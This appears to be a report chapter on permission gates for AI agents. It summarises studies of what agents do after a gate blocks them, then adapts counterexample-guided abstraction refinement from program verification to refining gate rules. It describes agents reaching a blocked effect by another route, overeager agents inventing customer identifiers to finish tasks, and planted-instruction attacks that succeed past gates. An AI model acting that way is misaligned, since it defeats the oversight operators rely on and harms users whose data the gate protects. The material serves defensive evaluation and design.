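When a gate blocks an action, the agent still has its task. The model receives the refusal along with its earlier context and proposes another action that might complete the task. If the forbidden effect is part of an easy way to finish, the model may next propose a different action with the same effect.

Coarse categories make such a proposal more likely to succeed. Suppose a gate protects customer records by blocking a "delete" tool but allows every call to an "edit" tool. An agent asked to tidy the database might replace an old record's contents with blanks. This loses the same information as deleting the record, but the gate allows it because it sorts actions by the tool's name. Agents in AmPermBench made a similar switch without having been blocked, editing a project file instead of deleting the stored files it listed. A gate at the database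 stops both the deletion and the edit if it blocks any change that would lose a protected record.

A little arithmetic shows how much retries can matter. Let m be the gate's miss rate for each attempt, and let r be the probability that a blocked agent tries for the same effect again. If these stay the same at every attempt and the agent may retry without limit, the probability x that it eventually succeeds satisfies

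x = m + (1 − m)rx, so x = m ÷ (1 − (1 − m)r).

With a miss rate of 10%, the agent succeeds 10% of the time if it never retries, 18% if it retries after half of its blocks, and 53% if it retries after nine in ten of them. The actual rate with retries is higher if later attempts fall into categories that the gate handles badly, and lower if the gate detects the effect in any form.

### What happened after blocks in one experiment

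In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how blocking affects whole tasks. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. The agents worked alone, with a planner and a general verifier, or with a planner and a verifier that also had the company's safety rules. Each task ran three times per model and setup, for a total of 2,970 runs. The verifier was the same model as the agent with different instructions. When it rejected an action, it gave the agent a reason, and the agent could revise the action. After three rejections in a row, the last attempt went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

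An audit then checked whether each run had reached the customer's goal and whether it had broken a rule along the way. These are the results without a verifier and with the one that had the safety rules:

| Model and tasks | Goal reached safely, no verifier | Goal reached safely, verifier | Goal reached with a violation, no verifier | Goal reached with a violation, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
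| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, verifiers blocked 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, yet the share of runs that reached the goal with a violation hardly changed. Across all runs with a verifier, agents followed over 95% of rejections with a proposal that the verifier accepted, but they seldom completed the task without breaking a rule.

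The totals also roughly indicate how often unsafe work followed a block. The verifier with the safety rules intervened in 157 of GPT-OSS-20B's 345 retail runs, and about 27 of those still reached the goal. Only about two of the 345 runs reached it safely, so at least 25 of the 27 contained a violation. Some of these violations may have come before the block, so the figure doesn't measure how often a block led the agent to choose an unsafe alternative.

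The verifiers and planners also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Sah and colleagues attribute most of the violations to invented identifiers, such as a made-up customer name. GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs, so the results may not apply to stronger models that rarely invent them.

### Why tests without the gate can mislead

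Running a gate over recordings of an agent that acted without one can fail to show how many violations the gate would have stopped. Ray uses a small invented model to show why. The agent makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, one more. A judge gives 40% of first proposals a high risk score, and 80% of those are forbidden. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of those are forbidden.

Without a gate, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of runs contain a violation. A gate that blocks high scores stops the first part of that sum, so the recordings suggest that violations will fall to 12%. But the agent's second proposal always gets a low score, and the gate allows it. After a blocked high-score proposal, the second one is forbidden 60% of the time. The true rate with the gate is therefore

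0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 36%,

three times the prediction.

A gate that records what it blocked can do much better. After a blocked low-score proposal, the second proposal is forbidden only 2% of the time, but it gets the same score as one that follows a blocked high-score proposal, so the current score can't distinguish the two cases. If at most 5% of runs may contain a violation, the best gate with a memory wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run. The best gate that uses only the current score and whether this is the second proposal wrongly blocks 0.86, and one that applies the same score threshold to both proposals wrongly blocks 1.14.

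Ray also proves that more recordings made without a gate can't solve the problem. Two systems can behave identically until they are blocked, after which one always proposes something harmless and the other proposes a new violation half the time. A gate that blocks only the first proposal would be safe in the first system but would fail in half the runs of the second. The recordings are the same for both systems, so no analysis of them can show which one an operator has.

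Ray then reran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded (4.7%). A gate that blocked 78% of all calls reduced this to 4 attacks, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate that blocked 12% of calls allowed 30 attacks. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without this lighter gate and 22 succeeded only with it. For the stricter gate, 34 succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as evidence that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Ordinary variation between runs may account for some of them, and a second set of runs without a gate would show how many.

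An operator therefore has to test the agent on the same tasks with and without the gate, and compare complete runs. Ray recommends that evaluators also report whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked it.

### Four causes of a harmful retry

The same second attempt can have different causes, and a log of actions often doesn't show which one applies:

- The agent may be overeager and treat the refusal as an obstacle to the user's task. Anthropic's tests of auto mode included real overeager actions, and Sah and colleagues recorded a similar case. A customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up an invented "John Doe", which the shop's software accepted, and completed the task. The obstacle there was the customer's reluctance and not a gate's block.
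- The agent may make an honest mistake. In another of Sah and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to change a flight before identifying the passenger. The verifier named the missing step, and the agent asked for identification and finished safely. An agent that misunderstands the reason may instead make another wrong proposal.
- An outsider may have planted instructions in something the agent read. The text usually stays in the agent's context after a block, so it can influence the next proposal too. Ray's reruns recorded attacks of this kind that succeeded with a gate in place.
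- The model may pursue an aim of its own that neither the user nor an outsider gave it. Neither Ray nor Sah and colleagues tested for this, so their results give no rate for it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan their steps around the gate, and they call the assumption reasonable but fragile. They don't test it.

The best response to a blocked action depends on why the agent tried it. An explanation can correct a mistake, and a clear statement that the user doesn't want the effect in any form may restrain an overeager agent. Neither removes a planted instruction, and a detailed explanation could help a model pursuing its own aim to find an action that the gate doesn't cover. An operator who can't tell which cause applies can give reasons at first and escalate after repeated blocks.

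### Explaining a block and offering another route

Explaining a block does help with ordinary tasks. ActPlane, the gate in the operating system, reached the right outcome much more often when it explained its blocks. ProbGuard's results were similar. Warning the agent let it complete about as many tasks as stopping it at the loosest threshold (47.7% and 49.0%), with about half as much unsafe behaviour (14.1% and 29.2%). But a reason isn't always enough. Sah and colleagues' verifiers also gave reasons, and their agents seldom finished safely.

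*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also gives the agent a plan to follow. Before the agent uses any tool, a model writes out the steps, their order and the conditions for each branch. A program verifier then checks that every path through the plan obeys the formal rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If the check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times.

Suppose an airline's rules allow an agent to cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A plan that goes straight from looking up the booking to cancelling it fails verification. Even with a correct plan, the agent may skip the check, so a monitor examines every tool call and blocks the cancellation if the check hasn't been done. The agent then receives the reason for the block and the remaining steps of the plan, starting with the check.

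Planning ahead also helps with duties that a gate can't enforce one action at a time. One of the rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, to make sure the change worked. When the agent writes the file, a gate can't check whether the read will follow, but a verifier can reject any plan with a path that omits it. Soteria also checks for unfinished duties at the end of the task, in case the agent didn't follow the plan.

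He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of them, these shares of tasks were completed without a violation:

| Tasks | No gate | Best of three other gates | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

In retail and in the tasks with files and documents, the agent had fewer compliant successes with each of the other three gates than with no gate. Soteria had no violations with any model, as expected, because He and colleagues count violations of the same formal rules that the monitor enforces. They had to correct some of those rules and add missing ones while checking the results.

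A comparison on the airline tasks suggests that agents with a plan can recover from blocks. With verified plans and no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the tasks, but only 38% without a violation. When He and colleagues added the monitor, the model still completed 62%, all without a violation. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed without a violation rose from 50% to 60%. He and colleagues didn't test the monitor and its reasons without a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much these and the plan each contributed.

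Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a gate. On the file and document tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as running without a gate. But it completed fewer of those tasks, 18.6% compared with 30.2% for the agent without a gate if violations are ignored. None of the three sets of tasks included planted instructions. A plan also can't help when the user's request itself requires the forbidden effect.

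## How program verification refines an abstraction

A gate that puts a harmless action and a harmful one in the same category needs another predicate to separate them, and somebody has to find it. Program verifiers have the same problem. A verifier tries to prove, without running a program, that the program never reaches an error such as a division by zero. Most programs have too many states to examine one by one, so the verifier groups them, and it can raise a false alarm when a group mixes states that need different treatment. Around 2000, researchers automated the search for the missing predicate by deriving it from the false alarm.

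### Describing sets of values

These verifiers use abstract interpretation, the theory that Cousot and Cousot presented in 1977. Two maps connect the program's values with the verifier's descriptions of them. The abstraction map α takes a set of values to its most precise description, and the concretisation map γ takes a description to all the values that fit it. For gates, α assigned a category to each action, but here it applies to a whole set of values.

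Suppose x can be 1, 3 or 8 at some point in a program, and the verifier describes sets of whole numbers by intervals. Then

α({1, 3, 8}) = [1, 8] and γ([1, 8]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}.

The interval covers five values that x never has, but it doesn't leave out any that x can have. Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, give the standard condition that links the two maps. They form a Galois connection if, for every set of values c and every description a,

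α(c) ≤ a ⇔ c ⊆ γ(a),

where ≤ means "is at least as precise as". The interval [0, 10] also covers 1, 3 and 8, but by this condition [1, 8] must be at least as precise as any other interval that does.

The verifier also has to work out what each instruction does to a description. If f is the instruction's effect on sets of values, its abstract version f♯ is a sound over-approximation if

α(f(c)) ≤ f♯(α(c)) for every c.

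The result then never omits a value that can occur. Suppose the program then divides 100 by x − 9. Subtracting 9 from [1, 8] gives [−8, −1], which doesn't contain 0, so the verifier has proved the division safe. If the program divides by x − 5 instead, the interval is [−4, 3], which contains 0, so the verifier warns of a possible division by zero, although x − 5 can only be −4, −2 or 3.

### Predicate abstraction

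Predicate abstraction uses predicates chosen for each program, unlike intervals, which are the same for every program. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, credit Graf and Saïdi with introducing the technique in 1997. The verifier builds a model whose states are the possible combinations of the predicates' truth values at each point in the program.

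The model has a step from one combination to another if at least one real program state in the first can move to a real state in the second. Every run of the program therefore has a counterpart in the model. The reverse isn't true, as an example from Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), shows. A program has states numbered 1 to 12, and the verifier groups them in threes:

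{1, 2, 3} → {4, 5, 6} → {7, 8, 9} → {10, 11, 12}

The program starts in the first group and moves to the second. From there it can enter the third group only at state 9, which doesn't lead to the fourth. State 7, also in the third group, leads to the fourth, but the program never reaches it. The model still contains a path through all four groups, because each step between groups is possible from at least one state. If the fourth group contains the errors, the verifier reports a path to an error that no run can follow. Such a path is called a spurious counterexample.

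To remove it, the verifier has to put states 7 and 9 in different groups. State 8 can go with either, because the program never reaches it and it doesn't lead to the fourth group. The choice is easy with three states, but Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split that creates the fewest new groups is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They use a fast method that keeps states like 8 with states like 7, though it sometimes creates more groups than necessary.

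### The refinement loop

Clarke and colleagues combined these ideas in an algorithm called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

1. Build an abstract model from a few initial predicates, usually taken from the rule or from conditions in the program.
2. Search the model for a path to an error. If there is none, stop, because the program obeys the rule.
3. If there is one, check whether the real program can follow it. If it can, stop and report a bug.
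4. If it can't, add a predicate that rules out the path, and return to step 1.

Step 3 is much easier than checking the whole program because it covers only one path. The verifier writes the path's assignments and conditions as one formula, and a theorem prover looks for starting values that satisfy it.

Clarke and colleagues tried the algorithm on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which two other verification tools had failed to check. After three refinements, it found a bug that nobody had discovered before.

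A real counterexample may also expose a mistake in the description of the problem. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program adds elements to the ends of lists, and the last element of each list has a link to itself. The rule is that no element may have both such a link and a link to a next element. The first counterexample was real, because the description of the starting lists accidentally allowed an element with two links to itself. Once the description excluded this, the next counterexample was spurious, and adding one predicate was enough to prove the rule for lists of any length.

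### A loop that takes and releases a lock

Programs use locks to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. A program that requests a lock it already holds may wait for itself forever, so a common rule forbids this. The standard example for CEGAR is a short loop, here in the version that McMillan used in *Lazy Abstraction with Interpolants* (2006):

```
do {
    lock();
    old = new;
    if (*) {
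        unlock();
        new++;
    }
} while (new != old);
```

The variables `old` and `new` hold numbers. The asterisk stands for a condition that the verifier doesn't model, so the program may enter the branch or skip it.

The program obeys the rule because it never returns to `lock()` while holding the lock. If it releases the lock, it also adds 1 to `new`, so the two numbers differ and the loop repeats. If it keeps the lock, the numbers are still equal and the loop ends.

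Suppose the verifier starts with one predicate taken from the rule, "the program holds the lock". The predicate is false at the start and becomes true after `lock()`. If the program skips the branch, it still holds the lock when it reaches the loop test. The model contains no information about `new` and `old`, so the loop can either end or repeat. If it repeats, the program calls `lock()` while holding the lock, and the verifier reports a double lock.

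The verifier then checks whether the real program can follow this path. Let n be the value of `new` at the start. The path requires all of the following:

- After the assignment, `old` equals n.
- At the loop test, `new` still equals n, because the program skipped the branch.
- The loop repeats, so `new` and `old` differ.

Together these say that n ≠ n, so no starting value works and the counterexample is spurious.

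The verifier now adds the predicate "new = old" and rebuilds the model:

| Point in the loop | If the program releases the lock | If the program keeps the lock |
|---|---|---|
| After `old = new` | Lock held, new = old | Lock held, new = old |
| At the loop test | Lock free, new ≠ old | Lock held, new = old |
| Next | The loop repeats | The loop ends |

The verifier no longer finds a double lock, because the loop repeats only when the lock is free. It also doesn't need to follow the loop any further, because the loop first began with the lock free and `new` and `old` able to have any values, which covers every later repetition. The rule therefore holds however many times the loop repeats.

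McMillan adapted the example from *Lazy Abstraction* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2002). Their program also releases the lock after the loop, and their rule also forbids releasing a lock that the program doesn't hold. Their first false alarm was a path on which the program released the lock and added 1 to `new`, left the loop as though `new` and `old` were equal, and then released the lock again. The predicate "new = old" removes this path too.

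A separate part of their program needs a different predicate, about a variable that records whether the program obtained the lock. Tracking every predicate everywhere would multiply the combinations of predicate values to check. Lazy abstraction avoids much of this work by adding a predicate only in the part of the program that needs it and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

### Finding the predicate by interpolation

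A person reading the loop can see that it matters whether `new` equals `old`, but a verifier needs a mechanical way to find this out. Craig interpolation, named after the logician William Craig, provides one. The verifier cuts an impossible path in two and writes a formula A for the part before the cut and a formula B for the part after it. Since the path is impossible, A and B contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula I with three properties:

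- A implies I.
- I contradicts B.
- Apart from standard symbols such as "=", I uses only symbols that occur in both A and B.

In the lock example, let L be 1 if the program holds the lock and 0 if it doesn't, and let subscripts distinguish a variable's successive values. If the verifier cuts the path just before the loop test, the formulas are

A: L₀ = 0, L₁ = 1, old₁ = new₀

B: new₀ ≠ old₁, L₁ ≠ 0.

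One interpolant is old₁ = new₀. It follows from A, contradicts the first part of B and uses only variables that occur in both A and B. Without the subscripts, it is the predicate "new = old". Craig's theorem guarantees that an interpolant exists for any two contradictory formulas in first-order logic. For many kinds of formula used in verification, software can extract one from a proof of the contradiction.

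Rümmer (2025) explains in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* why the restriction on symbols matters. Variables on both sides of the cut stand for values that the program still has at that point. An interpolant therefore describes the program's current state, so the verifier can use it as a predicate there. The formula A also contradicts B, but it mentions L₀, a value that the program has already overwritten.

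An interpolant shows why one path is impossible, but the reason may not apply to the rest of the program. Rümmer's example is a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers by starting from (0, 1) and repeatedly replacing (a, b) with (b, a + b). The goal is to prove that a is never negative. For a run with two repetitions, "b ≥ 1" after the first is a correct interpolant, because the second repetition copies b into a. But the loop doesn't preserve this condition from every state that satisfies it. For example, (−5, 1) becomes (1, −4). A proof for any number of repetitions needs a condition that the loop does preserve, such as "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0".

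Interpolation also made verifiers faster. Finding every step between combinations of predicates can take an exponential number of calls to a theorem prover. McMillan avoided this by attaching interpolants directly to the points along each path. On a small set of device drivers, his tool ran up to about 100 times faster than a similar tool based on predicate abstraction. In *Abstractions from proofs* (2004), Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues used interpolation to choose predicates and applied their verifier to C programs of more than 130,000 lines.

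### What the loop guarantees

If every abstract model is a sound over-approximation, CEGAR never declares a program correct when it contains a violation. Each refinement removes at least the counterexample that prompted it, so the loop always ends for a program with finitely many states. Every split leaves at least one state in each group, so the verifier eventually runs out of groups to split.

For a program with infinitely many states, the refinement loop may go on forever. Suppose a program sets x and y to 0 and adds 1 to both any number of times. It then subtracts 1 from both until x is 0, and the rule requires that y is also 0 at the end. A spurious path with one addition may lead the verifier to add the predicates "x = 1" and "y = 1". These don't rule out a path with two additions, so it adds "x = 2" and "y = 2", and so on. Each refinement rules out another spurious path, but the proof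 is never finished. The predicate "x = y", together with the program's test of whether x is 0, would have been enough.

Henzinger and colleagues proved in *Lazy Abstraction* that it is undecidable whether some finite set of predicates suffices to verify a given program, so there is no general way to know in advance whether the search for predicates is hopeless. McMillan's partial remedy is to restrict interpolants to a small language and enlarge it only when the verifier gets stuck. For suitable languages, this eventually verifies every program that has a proof whose conditions don't need "for all" or "there exists", but it doesn't limit how long the search takes or how many predicates it needs.

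In practice, users set a time limit. If it expires, they know that the counterexamples examined so far were spurious, but not whether the program is correct.

### Completeness and repair

CEGAR looks for the missing predicate on a whole path. Another approach looks for the operation at which the abstraction loses information. An abstraction is complete for an operation f if the condition for soundness holds with equality:

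α(f(c)) = f♯(α(c)) for every c.

An abstraction is complete for an operation when calculating with descriptions gives the same result as calculating with the exact values and then describing the result. For example, intervals are complete for subtracting 5, and both methods turn {1, 3, 8} into [−4, 3]. But intervals are not complete for the check that follows, which keeps only values equal to 0. The check removes all the exact values, −4, −2 and 3, but it keeps 0 from the interval [−4, 3].

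In 2000, Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari studied how to make an abstraction complete by adding as little detail as possible. Baldan and colleagues point out that the result is often far too detailed to be useful. For example, if a verifier that uses intervals must be complete for every check of the form "is the value equal to n?", no description may cover a number outside the set it describes. The verifier then needs a separate description for every set of numbers, which is no simpler than working with the exact values.

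Abstract interpretation repair, a method from 2022, adds only the detail that a particular computation needs. For the division by x − 5, it adds the descriptions "between 1 and 8 but not 5" for x and "between −4 and 3 but not 0" for x − 5. The verifier must also add the overlaps between these descriptions and the existing intervals, so that every set has a most precise description.

Baldan and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model of a car at a traffic light. The rule is that whenever the light is green, the car is driving in the next state. The model satisfies the rule, but the abstraction has no description for "the light is green" alone. Its closest description also covers a state where the light is yellow, from which the car may stop, so the verifier reports a false alarm. The repair removes the false alarm by adding a description that covers only the two green states, one with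 the car stopped and one with it driving.

The proof system also tracks a set of states that the program certainly reaches. Any violation in this set is real, so a finished proof contains no false alarms. If the abstraction is too coarse, the proof fails at a particular operation, which indicates what to add to the abstraction.

### SLAM and Windows drivers

The longest practical test of CEGAR took place at Microsoft. The SLAM project automated CEGAR for C programs, independently of Clarke and colleagues and at about the same time. Microsoft combined SLAM with a set of rules for device drivers in a tool called Static Driver Verifier. A device driver is a program through which an operating system controls hardware, and a faulty one can crash the computer.

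Drivers suited the method because most of the rules concern the order in which a driver calls Windows functions. For example, a driver must alternate between taking and releasing a lock. Checking such a rule usually requires only a few predicates about the driver's data. In an example by Ball, Levin and Rajamani, a driver takes a lock if x > 0 and later releases it if x > 0. The initial model treats the two tests as unrelated, so it contains a path that releases a lock the driver never took. Adding the predicate "x > 0" removes that path.

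In a run described by Ball, Levin and Rajamani, the tool checked 100 drivers, totaling 450,000 lines of code, against 80 rules. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. Each check had a 20-minute limit, and over 97% ended in a proof or a reported bug. During the development of Windows 7, the tool found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft applied it after all its other tools.

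*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) compared two versions of the SLAM verifier on 5,727 checks. For an older class of drivers, the new version reduced false alarms from 25.7% to under 4%, counting inconclusive checks as false alarms. For drivers written for a newer, simpler interface, the rate was under 0.05%. The first version's rate was high partly because SLAM saves time by building only an approximation of the best abstract model. The same counterexample can therefore come back even after the verifier has found the right predicate, so progress is not assured in practice. The new version analysed several instructions together, which made the model more precise, and looked for more than one contradiction in each path.

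Some of the improvement in Microsoft's results came from changing the programs that SLAM had to check. The designers of the newer driver interface wrote its rules while they were still developing it. If they couldn't express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface. On drivers written for this interface, 98% of the bugs the tool reported were real, compared with 90% on the older class of drivers.

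The guarantee against missed violations also depends on the software that implements the method. While developing SLAM2, Ball and colleagues discovered that the old version sometimes left out steps that the real program could take, so it could report a faulty driver as correct. They call this "a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools". They also compared SLAM2 with Yogi, another Microsoft verifier. On the older class of drivers, SLAM2 found 18 real bugs that Yogi missed and missed 2 that Yogi found.

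People also had to supply the rules and a simplified model of the rest of Windows, and a mistake in either could make a proof worthless. At first this work required verification experts. After the team wrote guidelines, ordinary engineers and interns wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 release. SLAM still couldn't handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and it couldn't prove rules that depend on complicated linked data structures.

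Microsoft has since retired Static Driver Verifier and left it out of the driver development kit for Windows 24H2. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL as the main replacement. CodeQL treats a program's code as a database and searches it with queries. Microsoft chose it because it works on a wider range of driver projects and makes new checks easier to write. The announcement doesn't mention SLAM's accuracy as a reason, and it says CodeQL can't yet perform all the same checks.

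## Refining a gate's categories from its errors

CEGAR, the refinement loop behind SLAM, uses a false alarm to find the predicate a verifier was missing. A gate's operator can use wrong verdicts in much the same way, although most of the loop's guarantees for programs don't hold for agents.

As of December 2026, no published gate for agents appears to use CEGAR itself. Dantas and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They suggest that a verifier could group low-risk actions such as read-only queries, concentrate on the risky ones, and refine the groups whenever a counterexample proves spurious. *ConVer* (2026) and *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) combine CEGAR with language models, but they use it to verify program code. In ConVer, a model writes a contract for each function, then relaxes or strengthens it depending on which check failed.

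### From a wrong verdict to a new predicate

Adapted to a gate, the loop has five steps:

1. Collect a wrong verdict. Candidates come from incidents, users' complaints about blocks, attacks by testers and replays of old sessions.
2. Confirm the error. Somebody establishes what the action changed or disclosed, and what the user or the organisation had authorised. A complaint alone doesn't prove that a block was false.
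3. Find a pair. For a miss, look for a permitted action in the same category. For a false block, look for a forbidden one.
4. Add a predicate that is true of one action in the pair and false of the other.
5. Retest the gate on the old cases, and on cases that nobody used to choose the predicate.

The second step also filters out misplaced actions and unsettled rules, which splitting the category can't fix. If the third step yields no pair, the category may have the wrong verdict.

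Let c be the mixed category and p the new predicate. The refined abstraction is

α′(a) = (c, p(a)) if α(a) = c, and α′(a) = α(a) otherwise.

Each refinement splits only category c in two and leaves the other categories unchanged. Lazy abstraction similarly adds a predicate only where the program requires it.

A pair of examples seldom determines which predicate should separate them. Suppose a harmless push went to the team's private repository on Monday and a leak went to a public one on Tuesday. The destination separates them, but so does the day of the week. In CEGAR, an interpolant comes from a proof that a path is impossible, so it at least gives a valid reason for ruling the path out. Here the reason has to come from the rule, which covers where private code goes, not when it is pushed.

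The gate must also be able to evaluate the predicate before the action runs, using a source the agent can't alter. The predicate "a stranger later downloaded the code" might identify many leaks, but the gate could only check it after it was too late to block them.

### Three refinements of the push example

In the invented organisation, 30 of the agent's 1,000 pushes would leak private code, and a gate that blocks every push makes 970 false blocks. Suppose now that 100 pushes go to public repositories and that these include all 30 leaks. (In the version that illustrated the best possible trade-off, three leaks went elsewhere.)

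The operator compares a blocked push to the team's own repository with a leak to a public one, and adds the predicate "the destination is public", which the gate can check with the hosting service. If the gate blocks only pushes to public destinations, 70 false blocks remain.

Sixty-five of those 70 pushes are updates to open-source projects and contain no private code. The operator therefore adds a second predicate, "the push contains private code". Only 35 pushes meet both predicates. Thirty are leaks, and the other 5 are false blocks, since they are releases that the user had asked for and had permission to publish.

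The only difference between the five releases and the leaks is that somebody authorised the releases. The operator asks a judge to read the conversation and decide whether the user consented, but the judge is wrong 20% of the time. It finds consent in 6 of the 30 leaks and misses it in 1 of the 5 releases.

| What the gate blocks | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Every push | 0 | 970 |
| Pushes to public destinations | 0 | 70 |
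| Private code sent to public destinations | 0 | 5 |
| The same, unless the judge finds consent | 6 | 1 |

The third split removes four false blocks and adds six leaks. Let e be the judge's error rate, and suppose that a leak does h times as much harm as a false block. The split is worth making only if

30eh + 5e < 5, which means e < 1 ÷ (6h + 1).

If a leak and a false block are equally bad, the judge has to be wrong less than 14% of the time. If a leak is 32 times as bad, the limit is about 0.5%.

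Auto mode's judge missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test. At that rate, it would let through about five leaks to avoid at most five false blocks. Anthropic keeps data leaks blocked even when the user consents, which amounts to not making this split.

A finer category helps only if the gate can reliably tell whether an action belongs to it. Sometimes the gate can use a better source than a judge's reading of what the user meant. If the organisation keeps a list of code approved for release, and the agent can't edit that list, ordinary code can look up the five releases there.

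Retesting also becomes harder as categories shrink. Another 1,000 pushes would contain only about 30 leaks. Even if the gate caught all of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate would extend up to 11%.

### What a gate lacks

CEGAR can check a suspicious path against the program's code. Nobody has a comparable formal model of an agent's surroundings, which include other people's servers and the user's wishes, so someone has to investigate each suspected gate error to confirm it. CEGAR can also end with a proof that the program has the property being checked, but when a gate makes no errors on the collected cases, the operator knows only that it works on those cases and others like them.

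The labels can also be wrong. If a reviewer mistakes an authorised release for a leak, the operator may look for a predicate that separates it from other authorised releases. Any such predicate will create two categories that need the same verdict, and the gate will then give one of them the wrong verdict.

Another difference is that a sound verifier errs only by raising false alarms, whereas a change that reduces a gate's false blocks may also make it miss more violations. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode's judge a detailed written policy for the tasks in their test. The share of harmless runs it blocked fell from 9.7% to 3.5%, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 91.6% to 89.2%.

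Finally, new kinds of action keep appearing. An agent may get a new tool, model or project next week, so the operator of a gate can never finish refining its categories.

### Hardening auto mode

Anthropic has refined auto mode by giving its judge more facts. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project's files to their last saved version, which does no damage if everything is saved but can destroy a day's work if it isn't. The command's text is the same in both cases, so the judge now receives the repository's current status before it decides. It also receives information about a push's destination. Neither fact determines the verdict, so the judge can still misuse it.

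Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested changes of this kind in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got past the judge. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more context, such as the visibility of repositories, the state of the project and rules for handling data. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

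On these unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. For example, if the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new version would catch about 60 of those 120 and miss about 18 that the old one caught.

Because the test used an unseen set, the result is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. It is weaker evidence that the categories became more accurate overall, because the announcement doesn't give the effect on false blocks. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7% isn't the miss rate in real use.

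### Learning rules from recorded runs

The closest published relative of CEGAR for agents' rules is a method by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*. It uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, in which counterexamples guide the search for a correct rule. (In CEGAR, they guide the search for a more detailed model.) AutoSpec starts with rules that experts have written and with recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each round has four stages:

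1. It finds the runs where the rules and the labels disagree.
2. A logic-learning program looks for predicates that are common among the missed runs and rare among the wrongly flagged ones, or the reverse.
3. It uses these predicates to propose edits, such as an extra condition or an exception.
4. It scores each edited version on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules.

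For example, a rule against destructive file commands might gain an exception for temporary files:

block e ⇔ destructive(e) and not temporary(e).

On 291 runs by agents that execute code or control robots, the rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.93 within five rounds. False alarms fell by up to 94%.

AutoSpec chooses from a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each field of work. If every predicate has the same value for a safe run and an unsafe run, no edit can separate the two, and somebody has to write a new predicate. AutoSpec's score gives most weight to F1, so it can accept an edit that removes many false alarms but adds a miss. An operator who considers misses much worse than false alarms would need a different score.

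*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adds protection against bad labels and against edits that undo earlier successes. A language model first turns each action into a record with eight fields, such as the recipient, the data and the authorisation. Formal rules then allow or refuse the action based on that record. After each batch of feedback, another model proposes edits, such as splitting a rule that is too broad. Ordinary code rejects any version in which two rules give opposite verdicts on the same record. The search then weighs the errors an edit fixes against the correct verdicts it overturns.

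A new rule has no effect until enough cases support it. Suppose s labelled cases agree with the rule and c disagree. VEPA starts from a prior distribution for the rule's error rate, Beta(α₀, β₀), and updates it to

Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s).

The rule becomes active only if a high quantile of this distribution is below a chosen limit. For example, with a uniform prior, the 95% quantile and a 10% limit, a rule needs 28 cases in its favour and none against.

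Under those settings, the best gate in the push example would never take effect. Its rule blocks private code sent to public destinations, and with 30 cases for it and 5 against, it exceeds the 10% error limit. The rule is still worth having because a leak does much more harm than a false block. VEPA lets the operator set separate limits for rules that allow and rules that refuse, so the limit for refusals could be looser.

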